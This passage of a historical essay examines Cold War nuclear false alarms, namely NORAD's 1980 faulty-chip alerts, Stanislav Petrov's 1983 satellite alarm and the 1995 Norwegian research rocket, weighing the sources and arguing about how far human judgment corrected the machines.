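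Odom was on the call within a minute. The call ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then SAC had changed its readiness and the emergency command plane had begun to roll. Odom thought the conference might have been avoidable but was prudent. The sensors had correctly detected missiles in flight, and a few more minutes of tracking showed where they were going.

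### June 3, 1980, minute by minute

Brief false readings preceded the next failure. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, records that on May 28 SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the display at the Pentagon's backup command center in Maryland showed 9,000. The numbers disappeared before anyone acted on them, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

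Six days later, false missiles appeared again, this time for longer. The table below combines Brown's memo, Hart and Goldwater's report, and a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). These sources differ slightly on the clock time, so the table counts minutes from when the first false missiles appeared on SAC's display, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

| Minutes elapsed | Event |
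|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number jumps, to 200. |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. |
| 3 | NORAD gives an all-clear: no sensor has detected a missile. |
| 4 | SAC's display has cleared. Crews shut down the engines but stay aboard. |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs. |
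| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference. The display then shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed already. |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference. |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
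| 29 | NORAD formally reports "no" confidence in the warning. |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends. |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert. |

According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's officers also phoned NORAD about the first missiles and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. They started the bombers' engines anyway. Brown explained to Carter that SAC does this even when it knows the data is ambiguous, because bombers on the ground have very little time to escape.

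The threat assessment conference is harder to explain. By the time the duty officer convened it, NORAD had given an all-clear and assessed the data as false. 220 missiles were supposed to have hit the United States by then, but no one had noticed an explosion. Hart and Goldwater report that the staff at every command post were already convinced the data was wrong. In their account, the officer raised the level of the call to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

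But a threat assessment conference set off protective steps of its own. The Pacific Command's plane took off after NORAD had called the data false, and it stayed up for several hours. Earlier in the alarm, the emergency command plane near Washington had taxied into takeoff position. According to a Pentagon fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), a senior watch officer held it on the ground because the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens.

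### The recurrence on June 6

After the first alarm, NORAD installed a program to catch the error if it happened again. It also put its computers back into the June 3 configuration to try to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault returned on the afternoon of June 6. The new program did not identify it in time, and the false data went out to the other command centers.

SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. A few seconds later the Pentagon's showed six missiles and the backup center's showed 2,020. SAC ordered its crews to start their engines again. This time the Pentagon held only a missile display conference, which ended about four minutes into the alarm because NORAD's assessment was "no confidence." False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC did not stand its crews down completely until 17 minutes after the first display. The White House's same-day note, *Another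 False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), called the data "almost identical" to that of June 3 and recorded that the emergency command plane had not moved.

NORAD had repeated part of the mistake that made the November alarm possible, by looking for faults on a system still connected to the bomber force. The separate test computer it had asked for was not yet running.

### A chip that turned zeros into twos

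NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with spaces for the numbers of submarine missiles and ICBMs launched. The spaces normally held zeros.

A device called a multiplexer assembled the messages for command posts after NORAD's main computers had analyzed the sensor data. Investigators concluded that a 46-cent chip in the multiplexer was randomly replacing some of the zeros in the messages with 2s. The errors appeared in different places for different command posts, so officers comparing their screens by phone saw reports of different attacks. Stray 2s explain the reports of 2, 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles, but they don't obviously explain the six reported on June 6 or the 9,000 on May 28.

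NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD "had no way of knowing" what it was sending to the other command posts. When SAC phoned about the two missiles, the officers at NORAD could answer that their screens were clear, but they could not see that their own equipment was the source of the false data.

The diagnosis was probably right but never certain. Four laboratories and contractors examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out as the cause. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation point. Brown also warned that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert.

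### How often officers had to judge a warning

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences held from January 1979 through June 1980, and most of them were routine:

| | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 | 4 |
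| Missile attack conferences, which include the president | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences resulted from heat sources whose infrared signal resembled a missile's, launches that posed no threat, or changes to the sensors. The senators described a trade-off in setting up the infrared satellites, which have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the officers with irrelevant signals.

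False data from computers and communications equipment was a separate and much rarer problem. NORAD's spokesmen thought it might happen two or three times a year, but nobody kept records before June 1980. The crews therefore had daily practice at dismissing harmless sensor readings but very little at dismissing an attack that existed only in a message from NORAD.

### Did people correct the machine?

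Hart and Goldwater wrote that the total system had worked properly in June, since the electronics had produced false information and "the human part correctly evaluated it". They rejected any suggestion that the country had been close to nuclear war. Their interviews suggested that all the command posts had recognized the data as false within minutes, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. Brown also credited "human safeguards". In his June 7 memo he pointed out that the sensor readings were on the same boards as the false numbers, so duty officers knew "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false.

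Pavel Podvig, who has reconstructed the June alarms from the declassified documents, concludes that keeping a human in the loop guaranteed very little, because the officers followed their checklists despite what they could see. If they knew the sensors showed nothing, he argues, they had no good reason to hold a missile display conference on either day, let alone a threat assessment conference. The senators explained the threat assessment conference as a way of closing the incident, which he finds far too generous. SAC's behavior on June 6 troubles him most. Everyone knew by then that the system was generating false messages, but SAC still sounded the alarm and did not stand down until 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference had ended.

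These two readings mostly address different questions, since the senators asked what the officers believed and Podvig asked what they did. There is good evidence that the officers soon realized there was no attack, though much of it comes from interviews with the Air Force. Even so, they continued for half an hour to follow procedures meant for a real attack. Starting engines was defensible because SAC could easily reverse it and it might have saved the bombers. It is harder to defend sending up a plane over the Pacific after NORAD had twice reported no attack.

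Nobody had to decide whether to launch missiles in June 1980, so the episode is weak evidence about how people would handle that decision. It does show that officers can doubt a warning and still follow the checklist. In October 1979, by contrast, the duty officer departed from the procedure and left the senior officials off the call.

The sensors also gave unusually clear evidence in both computer failures that no missiles had been launched. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarizes, argued that a false alarm could have been more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The Soviet training launches in March make such a coincidence fairly easy to imagine. If the Soviet Union had held similar training on the night of June 3, the satellites would have detected real submarine launches while the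 screens at SAC showed 200. Officers could probably still have recognized the false alarm, but they would have lost their strongest reason for doubting the screens, which was that the sensors had detected nothing.

Hart and Goldwater also had doubts about checklists, but for nearly the opposite reason. They noticed an "air of confusion" after the officers decided the data was false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed stray data. They thought checklists were necessary under such pressure, but were unsure whether any set could cover every situation or whether the training gave officers the right balance between following the list and using their judgment. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would cause officers to ignore a real warning.

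Official descriptions of the danger varied widely. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985 it testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". GAOSupported neither statement with evidence of a step toward launching missiles, and its 1981 report was mainly about how NORAD bought and managed its computers. The senators' account is better supported on how close anyone came to ordering an attack. GAO's wording seems to describe the wider danger more fairly, since Moscow might have seen American planes taking off without knowing why. When reporters asked whether such an alert could set off a "chain reaction" between the two warning systems, a Pentagon official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good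 as the American ones.

In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a June 1980 memo, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, arguing that SAC and the Joint Chiefs could not be left to review the problem alone. He also called for a command system that could survive a very large attack and let the president respond at a time of American choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". But in a July memo published by the Office of the Historian, he opposed a White House study of accidental nuclear war because it might start debates about weaknesses in the command system, "debates we cannot win".

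### The repairs

Most of the repairs addressed the particular faults that had caused the alarms, but several also gave officers better ways to check a warning:

- NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software until engineers had dealt with the faulty system.
- Engineers rewrote the line-check message so that it reported only the state of the communications and no longer contained spaces for numbers of missiles.
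- They added an error check to outgoing messages. It detects changes to the data between NORAD's computers and the receiving command post.
- NORAD got a display of what it was sending to the other command posts and an alarm that went off whenever it sent an actual missile warning.
- The command centers kept a voice line open at all times, so that officers could quickly overrule a false display.
- NORAD finally got a separate test center in Colorado Springs, away from the live system. It began limited operation in September 1980.

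SAC's orders also changed. Before June, the duty officer was to alert the bomber crews on any indication of attack. Under the new rule that Budura recorded, SAC would wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the warning, or until data directly from the sensors showed an attack. This change most directly addressed Podvig's complaint because it added the comparison with the sensors to the checklist.

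The investigators disagreed about the deeper causes. Hart and Goldwater blamed slow federal purchasing rules for leaving NORAD with outdated equipment. Engineers had conceived its system in 1968 but brought it into service only in 1979. The senators wanted warning computers exempted from those rules. GAO found no link between the purchasing rules and the false alarms, which it traced to procedural errors and software design. It blamed the system's long delays on divided management and on an order that NORAD use standard military computers unsuited to its work. Both investigations supported putting more of the management under one commander, though the senators wanted to keep the job of judging whether an attack was real separate from the job of responding to it.

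GAO put the cost of fixing the chip problem and the test arrangements at more than $16 million. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not led the military to raise its alert level.

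## September 1983: a Soviet officer judges an alarm false

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Soviet warning satellites falsely reported that the United States had launched five ICBMs. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the satellite control center that night, had a few minutes to judge the report, and he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Newspapers later called him the man who saved the world. Hardly anyone disputes his judgment, but specialists disagree about what would have happened if he had reported the attack as real.

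The alarm came three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had feared a surprise American attack for years. In 1981, as head of the KGB, he told its officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior people in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo shared this fear in 1983, to varying degrees. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, these could hit hardened targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes.

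### Why the satellites watched the edge of the Earth

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye", which had entered full service in 1982. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes long, narrow orbits that rose from about 600 kilometers above the Earth to almost 40,000. Each satellite spent about six hours a day high over northern Europe, where it could observe the American missile fields. The fields lay near the edge of the Earth's disc, viewed at a grazing angle, so a rising missile would soon appear against black space.

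This angle was meant to prevent false alarms. A satellite that looks straight down sees a missile's plume against ground and clouds, which reflect sunlight. The Soviet satellites avoided much of this problem by looking sideways. American satellites looked down and carried equipment that removed most of the background from the signal.

They probably also used a filter. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, infer that the sensors recorded only a narrow band of infrared light, at a wavelength of either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometers. Hot water vapor and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust shine brightly in these bands. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight there, and light reflected from the ground at a grazing angle must pass through a lot of air before it reaches the satellite. But the air also absorbs light from the plume, so a sensor would not detect it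 until the missile had climbed 10 to 15 kilometers at the shorter wavelength, or 30 to 40 at the longer one. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning in exchange for fewer false alarms.

This arrangement failed when sunlight reflected off high clouds. It was still the afternoon of September 25 in Montana, home of Malmstrom Air Force Base and its Minuteman silos. According to Forden and colleagues, Malmstrom lay directly between the satellite Cosmos 1382 and the sun when the alarm went off. They suspect that scattered clouds were high above the base, with little air over them to absorb the light. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun could line up with the missile fields and the satellite so that the clouds acted like mirrors. The computer reported a series of launches as one cloud after another reflected the sun.

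The exact geometry is a reconstruction, and Forden and colleagues say the clouds in it are a guess. The general cause is better supported, since Petrov and others who knew of the investigation also blamed sunlight reflected from clouds. Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not handle such reflections properly.

The system was also designed so that at most times of day more than one satellite would be watching the same fields, which made the sun unlikely to blind all of them at once. A full set was nine satellites, but going by the launch and failure dates that Podvig lists, seven were working that night. Each watched for six hours a day, so on average fewer than two were on watch at any moment.

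Engineers later rewrote the program that filtered out reflections. In 1984 the Soviet Union also stationed a satellite over the Atlantic that could watch the same missile fields from a different direction.

### The engineer on duty

Petrov was a software engineer as well as an officer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time improving Oko's programs. He regularly worked 12-hour shifts in the control center to keep up with how the system behaved. On September 26 he was covering for a sick colleague, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute.

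He had worked on the satellite system since its beginnings in the 1970s, and he thought that the military had rushed it into service and that it was still "raw". The early satellites did often fail. Only seven of the first 13 worked for more than 100 days. The satellites carried explosives that went off if they lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

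### Five launches in a few minutes

Most accounts of the night rely on David Hoffman's interviews with Petrov, first for the Washington Post article *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999) and later for his book *The Dead Hand*. There is no public official record, so the details depend heavily on what Petrov remembered years later.

The control center was in a bunker at Serpukhov-15, a closed military settlement south of Moscow. An alarm sounded and a red light on Petrov's panel flashed the word "Start", which in Russian means a launch. He recalled being in shock for about 15 seconds. According to the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked toward his post on a mezzanine above the control room. He shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work, though he said his own legs felt like cotton.

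The system first reported one Minuteman ICBM, then four more in quick succession. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, shown on the console as a 3. According to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, more than 30 computer checks had confirmed the attack.

According to Chatham House, Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites, and they matched the first warning. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that sunlight caused the alarm, because sunlight that lined up with Cosmos 1382 should not also have lined up with a satellite elsewhere in the sky. Either more than one satellite caught a reflection, or the readings he checked were not independent. Forden and colleagues mention only Cosmos 1382.

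He also checked with the operators watching the satellites' pictures on screens. Besides its main sensor, each satellite had small telescopes that sent down a wide view of the Earth in visible and infrared light. The operators could not confirm a launch.

Petrov was holding a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other, while another officer at the center shouted into the phone for him to stay calm and do his job. He told Hoffman that he reached his decision less than five minutes after the alarm began. He told the Russian news agency TASS that he had called his commanders after two minutes to say that the alarm was false and the computer had failed.

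### Whether the General Staff already knew

In some retellings, nobody above Petrov heard about the alarm until he had dismissed it. History News Network says the message was stopped before it could go up the chain of command. In WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), Petrov records a malfunction instead of notifying anyone.

Petrov, however, told Hoffman that the reports came so quickly that the system had automatically alerted the General Staff, which ran the armed forces, before he could judge whether they were real. A report of a single launch, he said, did not normally go straight there. Forden and colleagues think this is possible, because Petrov's account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information. In a post for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig is more definite and writes that the computer sent such alarms up the chain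 automatically, especially when it had detected more than one launch. Three years later he was less sure, and thought that some alarms, such as one for a "massive launch", might go up automatically, while lower command centers might have to confirm others first. The computer also had a category for "a group of targets", which seems to fit five missiles better than "massive launch" does.

*Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on the GlobalSecurity website, gives a third version, in which the satellite data reached the command post of the overall warning system, but that command post never warned the military and political leaders it was supposed to notify. The list does not identify its source for this.

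These versions are compatible if an automatic signal reached the General Staff's equipment while the officers there waited for the warning command to confirm it. In that case, Petrov's superiors already knew that the satellites had reported something. He could not have kept the alarm secret, and his call could only influence how seriously they took it. No available evidence shows whether Andropov heard about it that night.

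### Petrov's reasons

The reason Petrov gave most often was the small number of missiles. Instructors had told him many times that an American attack would be enormous, because it would aim to overwhelm the Soviet Union in a single blow. He remembered thinking that nobody would begin a war "with only five missiles". He also found it odd that all five came from one base.

This was real knowledge about how a nuclear attack would probably look, and it was his best argument. But it applied only by luck, because the number of missiles on his screen depended on the clouds over Montana. NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 had shown an attack of about the expected size, because someone had designed the test data to look like one. If Petrov had seen that display, the same argument would have favored a real attack. The count was also still rising while he had to judge it, and after the first report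 he couldn't know whether it would stop at five or reach five hundred.

He also distrusted the system because he knew it well. He had been debugging the main computer for several weeks, and few other duty officers could have known as much about it. According to the Chatham House account, the high reliability rating made him more suspicious, because he did not think the system could technically be so certain under those conditions. The rating of 3 might have reassured an officer who knew less, and it was mostly luck that a man with his background was on shift.

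Some of Oko's faults gave no reason to doubt a launch report. A satellite that fails or self-destructs will miss real missiles, but it won't report false ones. The software problems were a better reason for doubt, and Petrov knew those best. He may also have trusted the system more than the usual story suggests. In Time's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), he recalled that he and his colleagues had built it "to rule out the possibility of false alarms", and that he had put the chance of a real attack at 50-50.

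The lack of radar confirmation is the weakest of the reasons Petrov gave. Soviet radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, and Forden and colleagues estimate that they would have given leaders at most 15 minutes' warning. An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so real missiles would not have appeared on radar until about 15 minutes after launch. Petrov decided within five minutes, when the radars would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. The lack of radar detections could confirm his decision only after he had made it.

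The visual operators were looking at the missile fields directly, so they might have given him better evidence, but it is unclear how well they could see. Chatham House reports that poor weather prevented a visual check, in which case the lack of a visible plume proved little. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by a Russian institute that studies nuclear policy, notes that Petrov said in some interviews that the lack of visual confirmation helped him decide, and in others that the rules forbade him to use what the operators told him.

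Until the end of his life, Petrov insisted that he had acted more on gut feeling than on logic. "I told myself I won't be the cause of World War III," he recalled. In 2015 he put the chances that the alarm was real at 50-50, though after 32 years he may not have remembered exactly how sure he had been. If he did think the chances were even, his evidence had not settled the question, and he decided by how he felt about the two possible mistakes. An officer who reasons this way would probably call a real attack false too. Petrov's commanders had no way of knowing how he had decided, because he told them that the alarm was false, not that it might be.

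His choice was reasonable even at those odds. If five real missiles had been on their way and he had called the alarm false, his commanders would have lost several minutes of warning. But the Soviet military was apparently confident that enough weapons would survive a small attack for it to retaliate (Podvig 2003, *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*). Confirming a false alarm could have had much worse consequences.

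Petrov also needed some nerve, because he had to call a higher command center and insist that the computer was wrong. Podvig notes that Oko's designers were especially proud that computers, rather than people, did the assessment. Blair, who met Petrov several times, thought it mattered that nobody had trained him to respond to warnings by "checking boxes" and accepting the computer's assessment as final.

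### What happened to Petrov

Petrov's superiors praised him at first. Then investigators arrived and asked why he had not written everything down during the alarm. He answered that he'd had a phone in one hand and the intercom in the other. He believed they wanted to make him a scapegoat. In the end, the military neither punished nor rewarded him. He later explained that decorating him would have meant blaming someone else, above all the influential scientists who had designed the system. Those scientists may not have escaped blame entirely, since a semi-official Russian history that Podvig cites records a "stern conversation" between the defense minister and the chief designer. The history dates the alarm to July 1983, which Podvig thinks may be a mistake.

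Petrov left the military in 1984 and went to work for the institute that had developed the warning system. He gave different explanations for leaving, including his wife's illness and the trouble over the logbook. PIR Center's article claims that the military discharged him for revealing the incident without permission. It gives no evidence, and the timing makes the claim doubtful, because the story became public only in the early 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defense forces, told it.

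Foreign organizations then gave Petrov several awards, and a film called *The Man Who Saved the World* told his story. He lived on a small pension in a town outside Moscow and died in May 2017, though the news took months to reach the wider public. He told a *Time* reporter that the idea that he was a hero was nonsense and that he had just been doing his job.

### Blair's case that the danger was extreme

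Blair told an American television program that the incident was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. He believed that if Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated. His argument relied partly on launch on warning, which Blair (2014) wrote that the Soviet Union had adopted following the United States. It also relied on his view that by 1983 people throughout the Soviet system expected an attack and were prepared to respond very quickly.

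Good evidence supports part of this. Soviet forces were technically able to launch on sensor data alone, and the documents from 1983 leave little doubt that some leaders were afraid. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general who knew Andropov well, considered Andropov's distrust of American leaders profound and worried that a confirmed warning might have persuaded the leadership to attack first.

It is less clear who would have made the decision. Andropov was seriously ill and died less than five months later. The "nuclear suitcase", which would let a Soviet leader take part in a launch decision from a distance, was still under development, so much depended on the General Staff. A report by an American presidential advisory board, quoted by The National Interest, described Soviet authority over nuclear weapons in these years as "held captive" to the rapid changes of leader. This weakness could have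 made a mistaken launch more likely, because fewer people might have been able to stop it, but it could also have left nobody able to give an order in time.

### Podvig's case that Soviet missiles would have stayed in their silos

Podvig thinks Petrov deserves the praise he has received but did not prevent a nuclear war. His main objection to Blair is that the Soviet Union had considered launch on warning and rejected it. In the second half of the 1960s, a government commission compared strategies and recommended riding out an attack. The Soviet Union later built warning radars and satellites, which convinced most Western observers that it had chosen launch on warning. But the network had gaps that would make little sense for a state that relied on firing early. Oko, for example, could detect missiles launched from American territory but not from submarines.

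According to Podvig, the Soviet military also expected a war to follow a crisis lasting hours or days, which would give it time to raise the readiness of its forces and make them harder to destroy. A sudden attack on a quiet night did not fit this expectation. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was preparing to retaliate sooner, but its version of "launch under attack" meant launching after the first warheads had exploded.

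If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, according to Podvig, the warning would have passed through at least three higher command centers, belonging to the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognized it as false. If none had, he thinks the leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command, which makes a launch physically possible but does not order one. Everyone would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and there would have been none.

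Podvig is probably too confident about the higher command centers. For the first 15 minutes or so, the best evidence available to the officers there would have been the satellite data and a trusted engineer's report that the attack was real. Like the American officers of June 1980, they might have doubted the warning and still carried on with the procedure for an attack. But time would have helped them, because in a real attack the radars should have started to detect warheads after about 15 minutes, and the warheads should have landed after 30.

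Podvig's evidence about Soviet procedure also has limits, most of which he acknowledges. Almost no documents on Soviet nuclear incidents exist, so he relies largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He also seems to have become less worried over time. In a 2000 article with Forden and Postol, he called the incident "all but disastrous" and described the launch arrangements of 1983 as unclear. And even if a procedure required leaders to wait for explosions, frightened leaders might not follow it.

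### The Russian sceptics

Some Russians doubt that there was much danger. Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general quoted in PIR Center's article, said that the satellites were still on trial in 1983 and not yet part of the system for controlling nuclear forces. On this account, the false alarm was a normal part of testing new equipment, and it surprised the duty officers because they lacked experience. According to the article, Petrov's job was to pass the alarm to the main warning center, which would compare it with other sensors, and he had no authority to analyze the situation or launch anything. The article concludes that journalists turned "an ordinary routine moment" into a story about the end of the world.

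The sceptics are right that Petrov could not have launched a missile, and he never claimed that he could. They also have reason to be careful with his interviews, because his account changed on several points. In one interview he described a red button that sat under a sealed metal cap and was not connected to anything. Lata denied that Serpukhov-15 had ever had such a button.

But their larger claim is weak. According to Podvig's history, the satellites were formally accepted for service and on combat duty in 1982, the year before the alarm. Lata was answering questions by letter in 2020, and the article cites no document from the time to support him. The defense minister is also unlikely to have confronted the chief designer over a routine test. In his post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig wrote that this alarm seemed more serious than others, although he too doubts that it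 nearly led to war.

False alarms were fairly common in the Soviet system. The GlobalSecurity list includes one from March 1979, when a crew testing a backup computer switched it to combat mode without disconnecting a simulated missile track. NORAD made a similar mistake eight months later. In July 1978 a radar station near Irkutsk reported a Chinese test missile as an attack on the Soviet Union, and the program corrected itself after 25 seconds. The September 1983 alarm was unusual because the false missiles seemed to come from the United States, during a crisis, and the computer gave the alarm its highest rating.

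### What Petrov probably prevented

Podvig's account of Soviet procedure is better supported than Blair's. It explains why the Soviet Union accepted a warning system with such large gaps, and it fits what is known about how missile crews would have received their orders. Chatham House also accepts that the Soviet posture was to launch under attack. It still concludes that the alarm "could very easily" have led to nuclear war, but does not explain how that would have happened without explosions on Soviet territory.

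If Petrov had judged the alarm real, the most likely result would therefore have been a very frightening half hour for the General Staff, and perhaps for Andropov. The leaders might have issued the preliminary command, which Podvig thinks they could have done fairly readily. That would have removed the main physical barrier to a launch at a time when they already feared an attack. They would still have had to depart from their own plans in order to fire before any explosion. Blair's fear that they would have done so cannot be ruled out, but it rests on a judgment about their state of mind. Neither Petrov at the time nor anyone since has known how they would have reacted.

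## January 1995: a research rocket reaches the Russian president

On the morning of January 25, 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. The rocket was real, unlike the missiles on Petrov's screen in 1983, but it was flying away from Russia. Norwegian scientists and NASA had launched it from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. For several minutes, Russian officers may not have known whether it was an American nuclear missile. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. If he did, it is the only known case of a leader activating one in response to an alarm.

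### Why the rocket looked like a Trident

Norway had launched 607 research rockets from Andøya before the Black Brant XII, which was the largest yet. It weighed six tons and climbed to about 900 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Missile Attack' on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995). American submarines armed with Trident missiles sometimes patrolled nearby waters.

Forden and colleagues worked out what the radar operators would have seen. The rocket's first two stages fell away below the radar horizon. The third had burned out by the time it coasted into view, and it trailed the rest of the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then matched the speed and height of a Trident flying on its second-stage motor. The rocket ejected its nosecone at about the altitude and speed at which a Trident sheds its own. The radars' resolution was too low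 to distinguish the rocket from a Trident. Forden and colleagues think it nearly certain that engineers had programmed the radar computers to raise an alarm at this sequence.

Russian planners feared an attack that would begin with a single missile, though one missile flying away from Russia would seem an odd way to start a war, as five had seemed to Petrov. The rocket's path crossed the route that ICBMs would take from the main Minuteman fields to Moscow. A Trident on that path could have exploded several warheads at high altitude and blinded the radars, leaving them unable to measure the attack that followed.

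Russian as well as Western sources have raised this fear. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes a Russian military newspaper that described the same scenario in 2014 and another Russian paper that said the military had been studying it at the time. Neither the small number of missiles nor their direction would be reassuring in such an attack.

### What happened to Norway's letter

Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier. The Norwegian Defense Ministry's spokesman dated the letter to December 14, while most later accounts give December 21. According to Chatham House, the letter named the launch site and the areas where parts of the rocket would fall. It gave a launch period of January 15 to February 10 instead of a single day because the scientists were waiting for the right weather. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other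 of ballistic missile launches, but it did not cover scientific rockets.

Norway's letter about the launch probably did reach Russia, because Russian officials confirmed soon afterward that Norway had given notice. Senator Pat Roberts (1998), in *NATO Expansion*, told the US Senate that the letter "got lost in the mail", but David Hoffman's *Washington Post* article, which Roberts had printed with his speech, says that it disappeared inside the Russian bureaucracy and never reached the radar crews, though earlier notices had. General Eugene Habiger, a former head of US Strategic Command, said in Frontline's *how close did we come?*, a set of interviews for American television, that Norway had also sent the standard international warning to aircraft. Neither message reached the Russian command center.

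It is not publicly known which office failed to pass the letter on. Even if the letter had reached the operators, it might not have prevented the alarm entirely, since they would still have seen something that looked like a Trident. But they would have had an innocent explanation to check it against.

### From the radar station to the briefcase

Most of the detail about the alert comes from Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the nuclear briefcase, whom Hoffman quoted in a 1998 article. In it, Hoffman does not say that Devyanin was on duty that morning.

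In his account, the radar operators knew they could be reprimanded for a false alarm. They also remembered Mathias Rust, the West German teenager who had flown a small plane through Soviet air defenses in 1987 and landed in Red Square. A missile from that part of the sea could reach the submarine bases on Russia's Kola Peninsula in five or six minutes. The operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A general on duty received the report on a special terminal and decided it was better to pass it on than to be blamed for a disaster. His message set off alerts on three briefcases, held by Yeltsin, Defense Minister Pavel Grachev and Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff.

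The briefcase, called a Cheget, displays the warning data and lets its holder confer with the other two holders and give permission to fire, but it cannot launch a missile. In Frontline's interview *bruce blair*, Blair explained that the permission goes to officers of the General Staff, who decide whether it is authentic and then send the launch orders with the unlocking codes.

Habiger also said that the general on duty went to his checklist, which required him to notify the president. Devyanin, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), likewise called working "according to plan" the only possible decision. Petrov had stopped to judge the alarm and risked being wrong, but in 1995 it was safer for each officer to leave the judgment to someone more senior, so a single ambiguous track could quickly reach the president.

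Accounts differ on how long the uncertainty lasted. Habiger said the Russians recognized there was no threat within "tens of seconds" and finished contacting the president only because they had already started. Blair thought the confusion might have lasted eight of the ten minutes that Russian procedure allowed for detecting an attack, assessing it and deciding. Forden and colleagues cite later reports that Russian leaders tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert. An officer at the warning station told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1997 that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, and so required no unusual action. These accounts could be partly compatible, because the station might have worked out quickly where the rocket would land while the leaders kept watching in case it exploded high above the Arctic.

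It is also unclear whether the alarm affected Russia's nuclear forces. Blair said the forces received orders to raise their readiness, but that Russia did not disperse its mobile missiles or load its bombers. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that the Russians had gone on "some sort of" alert, though not a full one. Habiger denied that any force had changed its status. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alarm reportedly never reached the launch crews. None of the four gave a source that outsiders can check.

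The most dramatic details have the weakest support. Frontline's *a close call* describes Russian commanders waiting four minutes for an order to launch, until the objects fell into the sea eight minutes after the alarm. It cites no source, and Habiger and the Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin contradicted it in interviews for the same program. The timing is also wrong. If the rocket was near its highest point after about ten minutes, it would have needed roughly another ten to come down. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control specialist quoted by Russia Matters, wrote in 2013 that "we believe" senior officers had told Yeltsin he had to launch, but the quoted passage gives no evidence for this.

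### Whether Yeltsin really used the briefcase that day

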